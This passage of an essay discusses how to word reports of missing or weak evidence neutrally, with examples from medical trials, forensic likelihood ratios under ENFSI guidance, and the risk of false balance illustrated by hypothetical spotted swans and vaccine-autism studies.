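| A weak search found nothing | "Two trials tested whether supplements prevent age-related eye disease. Too few participants developed it to show whether the supplements help, harm or make no difference." |
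| A strong search found nothing | "In trials of people who had already had bowel polyps, those who ate more fibre were about as likely to develop new ones. A reduction of more than about 5% is unlikely, though many participants dropped out." |
| Mixed evidence | "Some studies found that light therapy helped people with dementia, and others did not. Reviews disagree about whether it can worsen agitation." |
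| Evidence against | "In one trial, 29% of people who took ispaghula husk had new polyps after three years, compared with 20% of those who did not. This is modest evidence that it raises the risk." |

These versions leave some questions of balance open. The second sentence about light therapy gives readers a reason to be hopeful, so a critic could say that it promotes the treatment, but leaving it out would hide something the reviewers knew. The sentence can still count as neutral if it accurately describes the results in the other groups. "Has shown promise" is probably too vague for that, and giving the size of the effect in those groups would be better.

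### Choosing the question

A sceptic can object that no rewrite could be neutral, because the writer has already chosen which question to raise. As with the memory herb, that choice can be evidence. Suppose journalists are three times as likely to write "nobody has studied whether this sweetener causes cancer" about a sweetener that does cause it than about one that doesn't. A reader who thought the sweetener had a 2% chance of causing cancer should then raise that to about 6%. Even a perfectly balanced sentence, or one that adds "either way", would not prevent this.

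The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that the wording is biased. If journalists do choose topics this way, the reader has learned something about the sweetener, and 6% is the right answer. Neutral wording can change readers' beliefs, as long as it doesn't change them more than the facts warrant, and one of those facts is that somebody had a reason to ask.

The reader goes wrong only by misjudging why the writer asked about the sweetener, such as when an editor chose it just for its catchy name. A writer can prevent this by explaining the choice. For example, "We checked all 20 sweeteners on sale, and nobody has studied whether 12 of them cause cancer" does not single out any of the 12, although it does single out sweeteners.

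Forensic scientists use a stricter solution and let somebody else choose the question. ENFSI expects the propositions to come from the circumstances of the case, usually from what the prosecution and defence claim. Scientists should not change them to suit the findings. The court therefore learns little about what the scientist suspected from a report on whether a suspect broke a window, because it already knew about the accusation.

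The likelihood ratio also depends on which alternative the scientist chooses. Suppose the chance of finding two glass fragments on a suspect's clothes is 6% if the suspect kicked the window, 0.3% if the suspect was never near it, and 12% if the suspect was standing nearby when somebody else kicked it. Compared with "never near it", the findings have a likelihood ratio of 20, which is "moderate support" for the accusation on the guideline's scale. Compared with "standing nearby", the ratio is one half, so the same fragments slightly favour the suspect. ENFSI warns that the alternative "he has nothing to do with it" may make the ratio as large as possible, and requires scientists to choose the most relevant alternative. If a suspect says nothing, the scientist may adopt the alternative that most reasonably reflects the suspect's position, but must state that a different one could change the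 result.

Outside court, there may be no opposing party to supply the alternative, and people may disagree about what the facts warrant. Someone who thinks a search had a 90% chance of finding evidence will object to a report that calls it inconclusive, while someone who puts the chance at 20% will not. Wording can't resolve that disagreement, but a description of the search at least shows them what they disagree about. If they read only "no evidence", each can imagine a different search.

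Readers also differ in what they know. "Two trials found no effect" may reassure someone who thinks two trials are plenty, but not a statistician who asks how large they were. Because the same words can be neutral for one audience and misleading for another, probably no sentence is perfectly neutral for everyone. But some wordings are still more biased than others. In the listener model, the choice between "no evidence that X" and "nobody has looked" can make a difference of nearly 30 percentage points.

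### What fuller wording costs

The rewritten sentence about light therapy is two lines long, while "no evidence that light therapy helps" fits in a headline. Editors will shorten long versions and may cut the part about the search, so it helps to put that part first. "No trials yet of light therapy for older people's sleep" is ten words and still makes clear that the research is missing.

Careful wording may also be misunderstood. In Testing Treatments' *Little Ogg*, a cartoon with a commentary, Hilda Bastian points out that journalists may miss the nuance or think the researchers are being "wishy-washy". She adds that even if everyone else gets the wording right, readers may jump to "it doesn't work".

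Fuller wording can also make people feel less reassured. This is no loss if the reassurance was unjustified, as with the early statements about beef. When researchers have searched thoroughly, fuller wording should reassure people more, because "several large studies found no increase in risk" is a stronger statement than "no evidence of harm". The problem is harms that nobody has studied because nobody had a reason to. "Nobody has studied whether this brand of tea damages eyesight" could alarm tea drinkers needlessly.

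A warning that applies to everything can have the same effect. IARC notes that studies can never exclude "the possibility of a very small risk" at the exposures they cover. This is true of any substance, so it is no reason to worry about a particular one. But readers who see the warning attached to one substance may think scientists suspect it more than others.

The most serious problem is false balance, which means presenting two hypotheses as comparable when one is far more probable. "No evidence either way", "inconclusive" and "we don't know whether" all risk this. Bastian imagines a community of giant blue swans with orange and pink polka dots living on the Nile. If nobody has looked for them, "there is no evidence either way about the swans" may be true in the sense that no search has produced evidence. But a reader who takes it to mean even odds will overestimate the probability by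 a factor of 500,000 if the real chance is one in a million.

Testing Treatments suggests that people can have more confidence in even a small study when the claim it tests is very unlikely to begin with. More exactly, they can have more confidence in the study's conclusion. If a search has a detection rate of 20% and no false alarms, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, whether the search is for spotted swans or ordinary ones. The spotted swans are almost certainly not there, but the search adds very little to that judgement.

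False balance can also occur when there is strong evidence on one side. Many large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, so "there is no evidence either way" is false, and the writer should report the studies. The swans are harder to report because the sentence about them can be accurate and still mislead. The writer has to add background knowledge, for example that birds of that size and colour would be hard to overlook on a busy river.

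Choosing which background to include again depends on the writer's judgement, and people often disagree more about priors than about what a study found. Plantinga and Pigliucci could agree on every word of a report about missing evidence for God and still object to each other's account of the background. Calling a claim "implausible" does not help much, because it gives readers an opinion without the grounds for it. If the writer gives the grounds, readers who disagree can at least see which one they reject.
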